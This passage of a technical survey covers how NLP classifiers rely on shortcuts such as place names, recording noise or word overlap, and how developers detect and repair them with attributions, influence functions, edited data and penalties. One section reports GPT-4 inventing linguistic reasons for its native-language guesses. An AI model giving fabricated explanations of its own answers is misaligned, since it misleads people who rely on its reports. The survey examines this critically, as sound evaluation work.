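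Other words on the list are harder to judge. The past-tense verbs "sagte" (said) and "erklärte" (explained) counted towards "translated". Spoken German more often uses a different past tense ("hat gesagt"), and the translators may have preferred the form that is usual in writing. The semicolon also counted towards "translated". This may be an accident of the dataset, or Spanish may join clauses with semicolons more often than German does, in which case the translators carried over a source-language pattern, as theory predicts. The attribution would be the same in both cases, but an analyst could distinguish them by counting semicolons in the Spanish speeches and in German translations from other sources.

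It is also unclear whether BERT uses the features that theory predicts. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues think the hand-made features are probably a subset of what BERT learns. As part of their evidence, they trained a version of BERT to predict those features and then to detect translations. It reached 89.3%, the same as a version that had skipped the first stage. But they acknowledge that BERT may have discarded the features in the second stage.

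### The topic floor

A follow-up study, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, measured how well topic alone could separate the two kinds of paragraph. The researchers used topic models, programs that group texts by content without seeing their labels. They then calculated how closely each topic *t* aligned with one label:

$$\text{align}(t)=\frac{\max(|t\cap O|,\;|t\cap T|)}{|t|}$$

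Here *O* is the set of original paragraphs, *T* is the set of translated ones, and the vertical bars mean the number of paragraphs. An alignment of 0.5 means that the topic reveals nothing about the label, and 1 means that it reveals the label completely. The overall score is an average in which larger topics count for more. Suppose 1,000 paragraphs fall into three topics:

| Topic | Translated | Original | Alignment |
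|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 210 | 90 | 0.70 |
| Budget | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Car industry | 90 | 210 | 0.70 |

Someone who knew only each paragraph's topic and always guessed that topic's more common label would be right 62% of the time (0.3 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.62).

In the real data, the score ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the topic model and the number of topics. Borah and colleagues call 0.62 the "topic floor" and recommend using it as the baseline instead of 0.50. BERT scores 30 points above this floor, but that difference does not measure its linguistic knowledge.

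Borah and colleagues describe 0.62 as an upper bound on how well topic can predict the label, but this holds only for the topics their programs found. Each paragraph belongs to a single topic, while BERT can use every word. In a budget speech that mentions Bilbao, for example, the name helps predict the label even though the budget topic doesn't. Subject matter could therefore predict the label better than the 0.62 bound implies.

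Topic could also help the classifier less than the score suggests. The researchers point out that some topics may reflect real signs of translation, such as verb forms. The score also rises by chance when topics are small, since a topic with one paragraph always has an alignment of 1. Randomly dividing 42,000 paragraphs into 207 equal groups, the number of topics that produced the highest score, would give a score of about 0.53.

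### What remains without the names

Borah and colleagues also used a program to replace the names of people, places and organisations with general tags, and trained and tested BERT with and without this change. In a more drastic test, they replaced every word with its word class, such as "adverb", and trained a smaller version of BERT on the result.

| Training text | Test text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
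| Original | Original | 92% |
| Original | Names masked | 90% |
| Names masked | Names masked | 89% |
| Word classes only | Word classes only | 78% |

Borah and colleagues conclude that names account for only a small part of BERT's performance. However, when they checked the masking program on hand-labelled sentences, it found just 42% of the names, and about a third of what it tagged was not a name. Masking names also leaves other topical words that a model can use, such as "Virus" and "Soja" (soya), which were among the top words in the earlier study. The loss of about three points therefore probably understates how much BERT relies on subject matter.

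After the masking, the 20 top words for "translated" contained no Spanish place names and more past-tense verbs. Borah and colleagues interpret this as a move towards proper translationese. But the place names would have dropped off the list anyway, because the researchers had removed many of them from the text. The list included the verbs "entdeckte" (discovered) and "starb" (died), along with "geboren" (born) and "Priester" (priest). These words suggest passages about history or people's lives, which use the past tense whether or not they are translated. For "original", the top item was still a bullet point, and "Alpen" (Alps) came second.

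The word-class result is the best evidence that translation leaves grammatical traces in these paragraphs. With almost no vocabulary, the model was 78% accurate, above both the topic floor and the 73.2% for hand-made features. Adverbs counted most towards "original", which fits earlier research that found adverb frequency informative. But this was a different model from the BERT that read full text, and it was trained on different input. Its accuracy shows that valid evidence is available, but the full-text BERT may have made little use of it because place names were an easier cue.

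A more direct test would use paragraphs whose topic suggests the wrong label, such as German originals about Spain and translated speeches about Stuttgart. If BERT relies mainly on place names, it should misclassify most of them. When such paragraphs are scarce, an analyst can swap the place names, which keeps the text more natural than masking them does.

### Speeches and interviews

Reyes (2026), in *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, first compiled ten features from the linguistic literature that should distinguish speeches from interviews, then measured them in 1,089 texts by American politicians. Nominalisations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "globalization", and discourse markers are linking words such as "so" and "however". The figures are averages per sentence, except for word length.

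| Feature | Predicted to be higher in | Speeches | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (words) | Speeches | 17.20 | 17.71 |
| Word length (letters) | Speeches | 4.39 | 4.25 |
| Adverbial clauses | Speeches | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| Passives | Speeches | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Speeches | 7.40 | 7.24 |
| Nominalisations | Speeches | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Personal pronouns | Interviews | 1.76 | 1.90 |
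| Interjections | Interviews | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Modal verbs | Interviews | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Discourse markers | Interviews | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Seven of the ten differences are in the predicted direction, but only those in interjections, discourse markers and adverbial clauses are statistically significant. The difference in adverbial clauses contradicts the prediction. After a strict correction for ten tests, only the difference in interjections would remain significant. The list is a weak standard for judging a model because most of the predicted differences hardly appear in these texts.

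Reyes trained one BERT model on passages from these texts and another on the same passages with names masked. The first made 9 errors on 468 test passages and the second made 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The passages clearly contained enough evidence besides names for both models to classify them accurately.

To find out what the two models used, Reyes calculated SHAP values for the words in each passage and matched words to features with word lists. Reyes then tested whether the average size of each feature's SHAP values differed between speeches and interviews. In the first model, the difference was significant for all four features tested: nominalisations, discourse markers, personal pronouns and interjections. In the second, it was significant only for pronouns. Reyes concludes that the four features significantly influence the first model, and that the second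 may be less sensitive to them.

The evidence supports neither conclusion. If SHAP values are larger in interviews for words of every kind, any word list will pass the test. The results fit this explanation, since all four features had larger values in interviews, including nominalisations, which theory associates with speeches. A comparison with random lists of equally common words would have revealed the problem. The test can also miss a feature that matters. If "um" always moved the prediction by the same amount, its values would not differ between speeches and interviews. Because the test uses only the size of the values, it also can't show which label a word favoured.

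As for the second conclusion, a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the models differ. Reyes would have to test the difference between them, preferably over several training runs.

The match with theory also covers only four of the ten features. Reyes left out the other six before the final comparison, some because they overlapped with other features and some because word-level scores could not measure them well. The six included adverbial clauses, the only feature that significantly contradicted the theory. The word lists are also loose, and count "now", "right" and "see" as interjections.

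Cleaning the data caused further problems. Annotators replaced the names of interview participants with a placeholder, which could itself reveal the label. Reyes also replaced the 50 words most strongly associated with the labels. These included "think" and "question", which were more common in interviews, though Reyes accepted that such words could be important features of the task. Asking questions is part of what makes a conversation an interview, so removing these words may remove valid evidence along with information about the topic. Some topic information remained even after the names were replaced. The word pieces with the highest SHAP values in speeches then included "contra" and "ceptive", presumably the two halves of "contraceptive".

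A deletion experiment would be more informative. An analyst could remove the interjections from one copy of each interview, remove the same number of other common words from a second copy, and compare how often the model's prediction changes.

### Dialect words that the list left out

If a model does not use the features on an analyst's list, the list may be wrong. In *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers*, Xie, Ahia and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish varieties of Mandarin, Italian and Low Saxon, a group of dialects in northern Germany and the Netherlands. They removed each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the label fell. From the words that caused the largest drops, they extracted a list of typical words for each variety.

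For mainland and Taiwanese Mandarin, the researchers already had 11 pairs of words known to differ, such as the two words for "pineapple". When one of these words occurred in a text, it was among the important words only 39% of the time for the mainland and 33% for Taiwan. To check whether the classifier was relying on something improper, the researchers showed annotators other words from the same texts. The annotators judged 74% of the mainland candidates and 68% of the Taiwanese ones to be unique to their variety. The original list covered only a few of the many genuine dialect words in the texts.

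A mismatch can also come from crude measurement. In some Low Saxon dialects, present-tense plural verbs end in *-et*, and in others they end in *-en*. Words ending in *-et* counted as evidence for the correct group of dialects only 1% of the time and for the wrong group 24% of the time. The count included any word spelled with *-et* at the end, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the many words where it isn't this verb ending explain the result.

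The classifiers were 98.7% accurate on average, but a classifier could distinguish standard Italian from the dialects by recognising parliamentary vocabulary, because the standard Italian texts came from the European Parliament and the dialect texts came from Wikipedia. The one annotator for standard Italian and Sicilian judged that 37% of the words extracted for standard Italian fit Sicilian equally well. The Mandarin data avoid this problem because both versions are translations of the same English Wikipedia text. However, the mainland uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones, so a classifier could tell the versions apart by script alone. Converting both to one script before training would remove that cue.

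Annotators judged 89% of the extracted Mandarin words to be typical of the right variety, compared with 70% and 60% for words chosen by a simple frequency formula without a classifier. This is a good result for Xie and colleagues' purpose, which was to find dialect words. It is weaker evidence about the classifiers, because a classifier that relied only on the script would also rate words in that script as important, and many of these would be real dialect words.

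### Finding theory wherever one looks

Language models can give reasons that match linguistic theory when asked to explain their answers. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) asked GPT-4 to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. GPT-4 chose the correct language from 11 options for 91.7% of 1,100 essays. They then asked it for reasons, and it gave many that a linguist might give, such as pointing out that Chinese has no articles when a writer had left one out.

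Some of the reasons GPT-4 gave were made up. It attributed the misspelling "affort", for "effort", to Arabic speakers confusing "v" and "f", although the writer had not confused those letters. It also explained "my fist job" by the position of adjectives in Spanish, which has nothing to do with a missing "r". Since a model trained on text about linguistics can produce a linguistic reason for any answer, an analyst should test each reason by correcting the mistake it mentions and running the model again. The analyst should also mask country names, since an essay might name its writer's home country.

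Human analysts can make a similar mistake with a list of top-scoring words. Suppose that 15% of the words in a dataset belong to a category that theory predicts will matter. If a model ignored this category, a list of its 20 most important words would still contain three words from it on average, and at least one about 96% of the time. Reporting that the list "includes" predicted words is therefore very weak evidence that the model relies on the category. It is more useful to compare the share of predicted words on the list with their share in the texts, using categories fixed beforehand.

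An analyst who finds an unexpected cue can check whether it appears in texts from another source. A real property of translation or dialect should appear there too, while an accident of one collection usually won't. The check is most convincing when the second collection covers different topics.

### Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from silence

Analysts can also remove all the valid evidence and check whether the model still works. For example, in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) Alzheimer's causes language problems, so a classifier should be able to learn something from how people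 speak.

When the researchers trained a speech model on the recordings, it was 97.2% accurate. When they cut out all the speech, joined the silent stretches together and trained the model on those, it was 98.9% accurate. Long pauses could be a legitimate sign of the disease, but joining the silences hid the length of each pause. In another test, a model trained only on the participants' speech classified the participants with 83.1% accuracy from the interviewers' speech.

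Background noise and other recording conditions probably explain these results. After the researchers reduced the noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 82% on full recordings and 63.1% on silence. Even the 63.1% may be no better than guessing. The study included 168 people with the disease and 99 without, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would score about 63% if the silent recordings kept roughly those proportions.

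The cleaning is unlikely to have destroyed real evidence in the speech, because accuracy on Mandarin recordings of the same picture task barely changed, from 81% before cleaning to 80.7% after. Silence alone gave only 57.3% accuracy on those recordings. There is strong evidence that the original accuracy depended heavily on recording conditions, although Liu and colleagues did not identify which conditions differed between the two groups.

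A word-level attribution would not have revealed any of this, because the cue was not in the words. The same kind of test works on text, as with the classifiers that labelled inference pairs without the premise. An analyst could similarly train a translation classifier on only the names and punctuation in each paragraph. If that classifier is highly accurate, the accuracy of a model trained on the full text is no evidence that the model uses the language, though it may still do so.

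### A classifier built from linguistic features

Developers can avoid some of this detective work by building a classifier only from features they have chosen themselves. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, did this for inference with a model called SLITE. It compares the nouns and verbs of the hypothesis, along with their modifiers, with those of the premise, and looks up how they are related in ConceptNet, a public database of word relations. It sorts each one into one of four groups:

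- Equivalent or more general, as when "woman" becomes "person", which supports entailment.
- Opposite, which supports contradiction.
- More specific, as when "person" becomes "woman", which supports neutral.
- Unrelated to anything in the premise, which has no fixed meaning.

SLITE calculates 17 numbers from these groups and from measures of word similarity. A logistic regression model then predicts the label from a weighted sum of these numbers.

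The researchers tested SLITE on SICK, a dataset of short and fairly simple sentence pairs. On a version without neutral pairs, SLITE was 96% accurate and RoBERTa 98%, so SLITE made about twice as many errors. With all three labels, SLITE's accuracy was 83%. Other researchers had since relabelled SICK, and on pairs whose label had not changed, SLITE scored 85.9% and BERT 88.7%. On pairs whose label had changed, SLITE did better when both models were trained on the new labels (50.8% against 29.4%), but it still got about half of them wrong. Torres-Moreno and colleagues take SLITE's advantage on these pairs as evidence that BERT had overfitted to quirks of the labelling.

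Much of the 96% comes from one simple feature, which measures how many words match between the two sentences and falls almost to zero if it finds an opposite or a mismatched negation. Used alone, this feature was 94% accurate on the two-label version. It suits SICK but resembles the "not" model's shortcut. Although the feature has a linguistic justification, the model would be using it wrongly in the earlier example, where the premise "The shop is open only in the morning" entails "The shop is not open in the evening". "Open" follows "not" in only one of the sentences, so SLITE's rules treat the pair as a contradictory match and cut several of its scores to a hundredth of their value.

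Some of SLITE's other features are hard to justify linguistically. Several measure entropy, which here means how much the similarities between words vary after the program has removed certain groups. In one correctly labelled pair, one of these features contributed more than any other feature. A developer can calculate that contribution exactly, but this does little to show whether the feature is valid evidence.

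A transparent model does give a clear view of its errors. SLITE predicted with 99.5% confidence that a woman "putting away an instrument" entails that she is "playing an instrument". The contributions of the 17 features show that ConceptNet linked "instrument" with "playing" and that hardly anything counted against entailment, so a developer can see that the database needs information about mutually exclusive actions.

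Developers can predict some failures before testing. Torres-Moreno and colleagues have not yet run SLITE on HANS, the test set for word-overlap shortcuts. SLITE's features record which words match but not who did what to whom, so it will probably classify "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge".

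## Repairing a model through its data and training

Once a developer has confirmed that a model depends on a cue and judged the cue invalid, they can disable features inside the trained model. Less intrusive repairs retrain the model with certain words deleted, with different examples, or with an extra term in the training objective.

### Deleting words by hand

The crowd workers used LIME to clean a newsgroup dataset for a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Before cleaning, the classifier labelled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested it on 819 web pages from each side, where it scored only 57.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned from author names and message headers, which web pages lack. When the researchers removed many such words by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0%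 on the web pages, so a developer who looked only at held-out posts would have kept the classifier that did worse on web pages.

The crowd workers then tried the same cleaning with LIME's help. They were not machine learning experts and did not know about the web pages. In the first round, ten workers chose words to delete, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers examined each of these, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers. Each worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average.

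When a program picked posts whose explanations together covered as many influential words as possible, workers removed about 200 words over three rounds, compared with 157 when they saw random posts. Choosing posts this way also led to classifiers that did better on the web pages.

The experiment had no group of workers who chose words without seeing explanations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from LIME rather than from the workers' common sense about names and headers. Deletion also removes every use of a word, which is harmless for an author's name, but a model trained without the word "not" can't learn what it means.

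### Finding the words by comparing datasets

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to find shortcut words with less human effort. Their method has three steps:

1. Use attention weights to list the words that most influence a BERT classifier on one dataset.
2. Run the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task, and keep the words that matter much more on the first. "Good" should matter in any kind of review, while "Spielberg" matters only in reviews of films.
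3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, the word is probably real evidence that is specific to the subject, such as "delicious" for restaurants, and it comes off the list.

Crowd workers then judged whether the top 50 words really determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The share of words that were shortcuts rose from 2% after the first step to 32% after the third for film reviews, and from 78% to 100% for kitchen products. Most words on the film list were thus still legitimate evidence, and the researchers masked only the words that the crowd workers had confirmed as shortcuts.

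Retraining on the masked texts changed accuracy on other kinds of review by between −0.2 and +1.4 percentage points. The largest gain was from 71.5% to 72.8%, for a classifier trained on reviews of kitchen products and tested on film reviews. Accuracy on kitchen reviews that contained the masked words stayed at 99.15%, so nearly all of the small benefit was outside the training distribution.

Wang and colleagues also report a fairer classifier for telling surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Masking shortcut words during training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly because accuracy on women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. When the researchers also masked the words in the test texts, accuracy on women was 99.1% and the gap was 4.6 points.

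The comparison assumes that the second dataset doesn't contain the shortcut. In both SNLI and MNLI, "not" is a sign of contradiction, so the word would pass as genuine evidence if the two were compared. A developer needs a second dataset that was collected differently, and for many tasks none exists.

### Tracing an error to training examples

Deleting words can't repair a shortcut such as word overlap, which depends on how two sentences relate. The developer can instead look for the training examples responsible for an error. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics for this purpose. It estimates how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model, without actually retraining it. The influence of training example *z* on test example *z*′ is

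$$I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

*L* is the loss, which is larger when the model fits an example worse. Each gradient describes how the loss changes with the model's parameters θ. The influence is positive if the adjustments that improve the fit to *z* also improve the fit to *z*′. *H* is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain each parameter. To explain a mistake, the developer calculates *L*(*z*′) for the label the model chose, not the correct one.

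The mathematics assumes a simpler kind of model than BERT, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, checked the estimates by retraining. They used 10,000 training examples for each task. For natural language inference, removing the 10% that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% had almost no effect. For sentiment, the figures were 6.0% and 1.7%. The estimates are therefore informative about groups of examples, but they are slow to compute, taking about ten minutes for each test text on a single graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion to the number of training examples, using all 393,000 MNLI pairs would take more than six hours per test text.

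In one of their test pairs, from HANS, the premise was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", and the hypothesis was the same statement in the active voice. BERT correctly answered "entailment", but in the training pairs that most supported this answer, the premise and hypothesis shared words, as in "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", and had nothing to do with active and passive verbs. This suggests that BERT was right for the wrong reason, which a list of highlighted words would probably not have revealed.

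For the HANS pairs, the most influential training pairs tended to have high word overlap. This tendency was only about a fifth as strong for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. When Han and colleagues added a negation to HANS hypotheses, overlap became less typical of the influential pairs and negation more typical, which they interpret as two shortcuts competing. However, influential training pairs may contain negation just because they resemble the test pair, and the researchers acknowledge that such a pattern does not by itself prove that the model exploits a cue. They did not test a repair.

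In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published *Under the Influence*, a larger test of whether influence functions find the right examples. They trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical phenomenon, such as the use of words like "anymore" that normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). If only the model trained on all the sentences preferred the grammatical version of a test sentence, it had presumably learned the pattern from the sentences removed from the other model's training data, so a good influence method should identify them. On average, the methods did find relevant examples, but these did not always contain the phenomenon itself. The number of relevant examples, and how they were relevant, depended on the phenomenon, the size of the model and the method.

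A developer should therefore read the top-ranked examples before removing them. Some may have wrong labels, which are easy to correct. Others may support the error only indirectly, and deleting them could also remove useful evidence.

Researchers have also built influence scores into training. *Influence Tuning* (2021) compares two small groups of training examples that have the same label as a probe text, one with the probe's suspected shortcut and one without. If the shortcut is irrelevant, both groups should influence the prediction about equally, so the method adds a training loss term that penalises the difference. For the "not" model, it would compare contradictions with and without "not". *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to find training examples that promote toxic output in language models with billions of parameters. It then penalises the model for learning from them, because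 filtering out toxic text has generally worked less well than other remedies.

### Adding edited examples

Developers can also add examples in which the shortcut no longer works. A popular method is counterfactually augmented data, which pairs training examples with slightly edited copies that have a different correct label, unlike the counterfactual edits described earlier, which keep the label. Suppose the premise is "Two children are eating pizza" and the hypothesis is "The two children are eating something", which is an entailment. A crowd worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to make a contradiction. Every other word is now equally common under both labels, so the model should learn to rely on the verb instead of the rest of the sentence.

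*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) points out that this is also the method's weakness. The word "two" has become uninformative as well, although in another pair, changing "two" to "three" would be the whole reason for a contradiction. The paper proves that leaving valid evidence unedited can hurt a simple linear model in which the valid evidence and the shortcut are equally strong. If the edits change all the valid evidence, the model learns to ignore the shortcut. If they cover less than about 77% of it, measured by squared signal strength, the model ends up further from the ideal than it would have been without the edited examples.

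They then trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 inference pairs. Each set contained either ordinary SNLI pairs or pairs with a single type of edit. The table gives accuracy on edited test pairs.

| Training data | Test: words swapped | Test: words inserted | Test: phrases replaced | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Words swapped | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
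| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on swaps or insertions made the model better at handling the same type of edit but worse at handling the others. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the other edits.

Mixing types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI even when the number of examples stayed the same. But as the dataset grew, crowd workers apparently kept making the same kinds of edit, and beyond about 2,000 examples, training on ordinary SNLI pairs gave higher accuracy. The result also depended on the model. Training on the full set of edited pairs gave BERT slightly higher MNLI accuracy than the same amount of ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but gave the stronger RoBERTa lower accuracy (70.0% against 73.8%).

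Training on the edited data made the "not" shortcut worse. Crowd workers often turned a hypothesis into a contradiction by negating it, as the crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had done, so an even larger share of the negated hypotheses were contradictions. Joshi and He tested the models on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

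Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, similarly found that adding edited examples to a dataset improved results on other datasets, but that adding the same number of ordinary examples worked just as well. If editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

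Freer edits may do better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment, without keeping the changes as small as possible. On most sentiment datasets from other sources, the resulting classifiers outperformed those trained on the crowd workers' minimal edits. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, since freer rewriting changes more kinds of evidence. *SALAD* (2025) uses a large language model to make small edits for sentiment and sexism detection. It first identifies the word classes whose removal most reduces a classifier's accuracy, then gives the language model each text's words from those classes as candidates for editing. Guiding the edits this way may narrow the repair, since a classifier trained on edits that fall mostly on adjectives could learn to neglect everything else.

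A developer who has already confirmed one shortcut can be more selective. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that models such as BERT learn a good deal from the minority of training examples that contradict a shortcut, and fail when there are too few of them. For the "not" model, these are entailed and neutral pairs that contain "not". The developer can write more of these pairs or rebalance the groups to give the existing ones more weight.

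### Penalising attributions

Instead of changing the examples, a developer can tell the training algorithm which words the model should not rely on. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{w\in S}\phi(w)^2$$

*L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary loss, *S* is the set of forbidden words in the text, φ(*w*) is a word's attribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the ordinary loss is 0.20, "Muslim" has an attribution of 1.5 and λ is 0.1. The total is 0.20 + 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.425. If reducing the attribution to 0.5 raises the ordinary loss to 0.25, the total still falls to 0.275, so training favours the change.

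Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used this formula on classifiers that treated words such as "Muslim" and "black" as signs of hate speech. Their attribution method masks a word and records how far the "hate" score falls, averaged over many versions of the text with different neighbouring words. The average measures how much the word contributes regardless of its context. The penalty can therefore reduce the classifier's response to "Muslim" alone while still allowing a response to "Muslim" next to a threat.

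They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained one of 25 identity words. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so they counted every "hate" label on an article as a false alarm. For comparison, they also deleted the identity words from all the texts. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

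| Repair | F1 score on Gab | Hate speech found on Gab | News articles labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4% | 90.1% |

Deleting the words reduced false alarms about as much as applying the stronger penalty did, but the penalised classifier found more of the hate speech. This is good evidence that the penalty can do something deletion can't. The advantage on Gab itself is less certain, because the difference between 67.9 and 69.5 is small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the gain was again outside the training distribution. The gain was also smaller for a classifier trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, which already labelled 92.3% of the articles correctly and reached 95.4% with the stronger penalty.

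### Letting users click on words

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) presents a web tool built around such penalties. The tool highlights the words that influenced a prediction, and the user marks words that the model should use or ignore, either in a single text or in every text that contains them. The tool then retrains the model with a penalty on the distance between the model's attributions and the user's choices. When users review single texts, the tool shows only training texts that the model labels correctly, so their feedback corrects the reasons behind correct predictions.

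Lee and colleagues simulated the users' feedback. For sentiment, they used existing human marks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Accuracy on SST rose from 93.4% to 94.7% at best. The largest gain on other datasets was from 82.0% to 94.5%, on a set of long film reviews. For hate speech, the simulated user told the model to ignore identity words. They tried six versions of this repair on three unseen datasets, and none improved accuracy on all three. The version that helped most on one dataset, raising accuracy from 64.5% to 67.9%, reduced it from 88.2% to 86.3% on another.

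### Gains on unseen datasets

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 combinations of attribution method and penalty, using words that people had marked as the reason for each label. None of the penalised models was significantly better than an ordinary one on the dataset it had learned from, but several were significantly better on unseen datasets. With a penalty on attention weights, for example, accuracy on SST changed from 94.2% to 93.9%, while accuracy on Yelp restaurant reviews rose from 92.1% to 94.8%.

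Using a general dictionary of sentiment words worked about as well as having people mark individual reviews when the researchers tested on unseen datasets, but it did worse on CheckList-style tests.

For inference, it is less clear what improved. Most of the gradient-based penalties raised the score for transfer to unseen MNLI pairs from 46 to between 52 and 55. But on contrast sets, where the meaning changes between versions, these models got every version right only 16% to 17% of the time, about the same as without a penalty.

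Joshi, Chan and colleagues also estimate that 30 minutes of marking words, enough for only 16 reviews at their annotators' speed, improves a sentiment model about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. On the sentiment contrast sets, the model got every version right in 72.2% of sets after 30 minutes of marking, 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling and 71.8% with neither. These differences are far smaller than the variation between training runs, so more runs are needed to support the estimate.

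The number of runs matters for the main result too. Three groups trained the same language model, BigBird, on SST with and without a penalty based on the average absolute difference from human marks, then tested it on the same long film reviews. The third group, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), used 15 runs in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*.

| Experiment | Without penalty | With penalty |
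|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 3 runs | 89.8 | 96.2 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 15 runs | 91.0 | 93.1 |

The first two rows report accuracy and the third reports an F1 score, and they don't all use the same attribution method. Even so, the results without a penalty differ by nine points, while those with a penalty differ by only three. Much of the apparent gain in the first row probably comes from comparison with an unusually poor model trained without the penalty. Ferreira and colleagues found that some runs without the penalty happen to transfer badly, and that the penalty makes such runs less common. That is a benefit, but a developer could get some of it by training several models and keeping the one that does best on data from another source.

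### Satisfying the penalty without dropping the cue

A model can still use a word after the penalty has lowered that word's attribution score, because each layer of a transformer mixes information between words. For example, if a developer penalises the last layer's attention to "Spielberg", the lower layers can copy information about the name into the representation of "great". The last layer can then avoid the penalty by attending only to "great", while the director's name still affects the prediction.

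Ferreira and colleagues found evidence that a penalty on last-layer attention changed a model's explanation much more than the model itself. They checked penalised models with attribution methods not used in training, and measured how often each method ranked a word that people had marked above one that they had not. Random scores would give 50%. The penalty raised the figure for last-layer attention from 35.6% to 78.6%. Of the five other methods, four hardly changed and one rose from 59.0% to 64.5%.

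A penalty on a method that tracks attention through every layer is harder to evade. When the researchers forced a model to satisfy such a penalty during training, all the other methods also gave more weight to the words that people had marked, so the model probably did rely on those words more. But its F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST and fell on all four unseen datasets. Greater reliance on the marked words therefore does not explain why the milder penalties improved transfer.

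Kennedy and colleagues report that identity words became much less important after their repair, but they measured this with the same attribution method they had used for the penalty. The scores could therefore have fallen even if the classifier still relied on those words. The drop in false alarms on news articles is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the attribution method. After any such repair, the developer should repeat the test with counterfactual edits.

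The developer can also train on such edits directly. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) proposes changing the parts of an input that people have marked as irrelevant and training the model to give the same answer. Because this constrains the model's output, moving the cue to another layer doesn't get around the constraint. The method can provably limit how much the irrelevant parts affect the output, but it may not fully suppress their effect when they can vary in many ways. For example, a developer can systematically swap the words in a list of 25 identity words, but the irrelevant parts of a 200-word review have far more possible variations than any training run could cover.

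## Repairing a model by changing its internal features

A developer can also edit the trained model instead of changing its training data. Each layer of a neural network turns a text into a list of numbers. Some of these numbers, called internal features, rise when a recognisable pattern, such as a person's name, appears in the text. If someone can tell what a feature responds to and judges the feature irrelevant to the task, the developer can switch it off.

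### Thirty word clouds

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tried this on small convolutional networks with 30 features each. Every feature responded to a pattern of two, three or four consecutive words, and its value was the strength of the best match anywhere in the text. A final layer calculated a score for each label as a weighted sum of the 30 values.

The researchers used relevance propagation to find the training phrases that had activated each feature, and displayed them as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger matches. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the label it was evidence for, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the label that the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled the feature with a mask:

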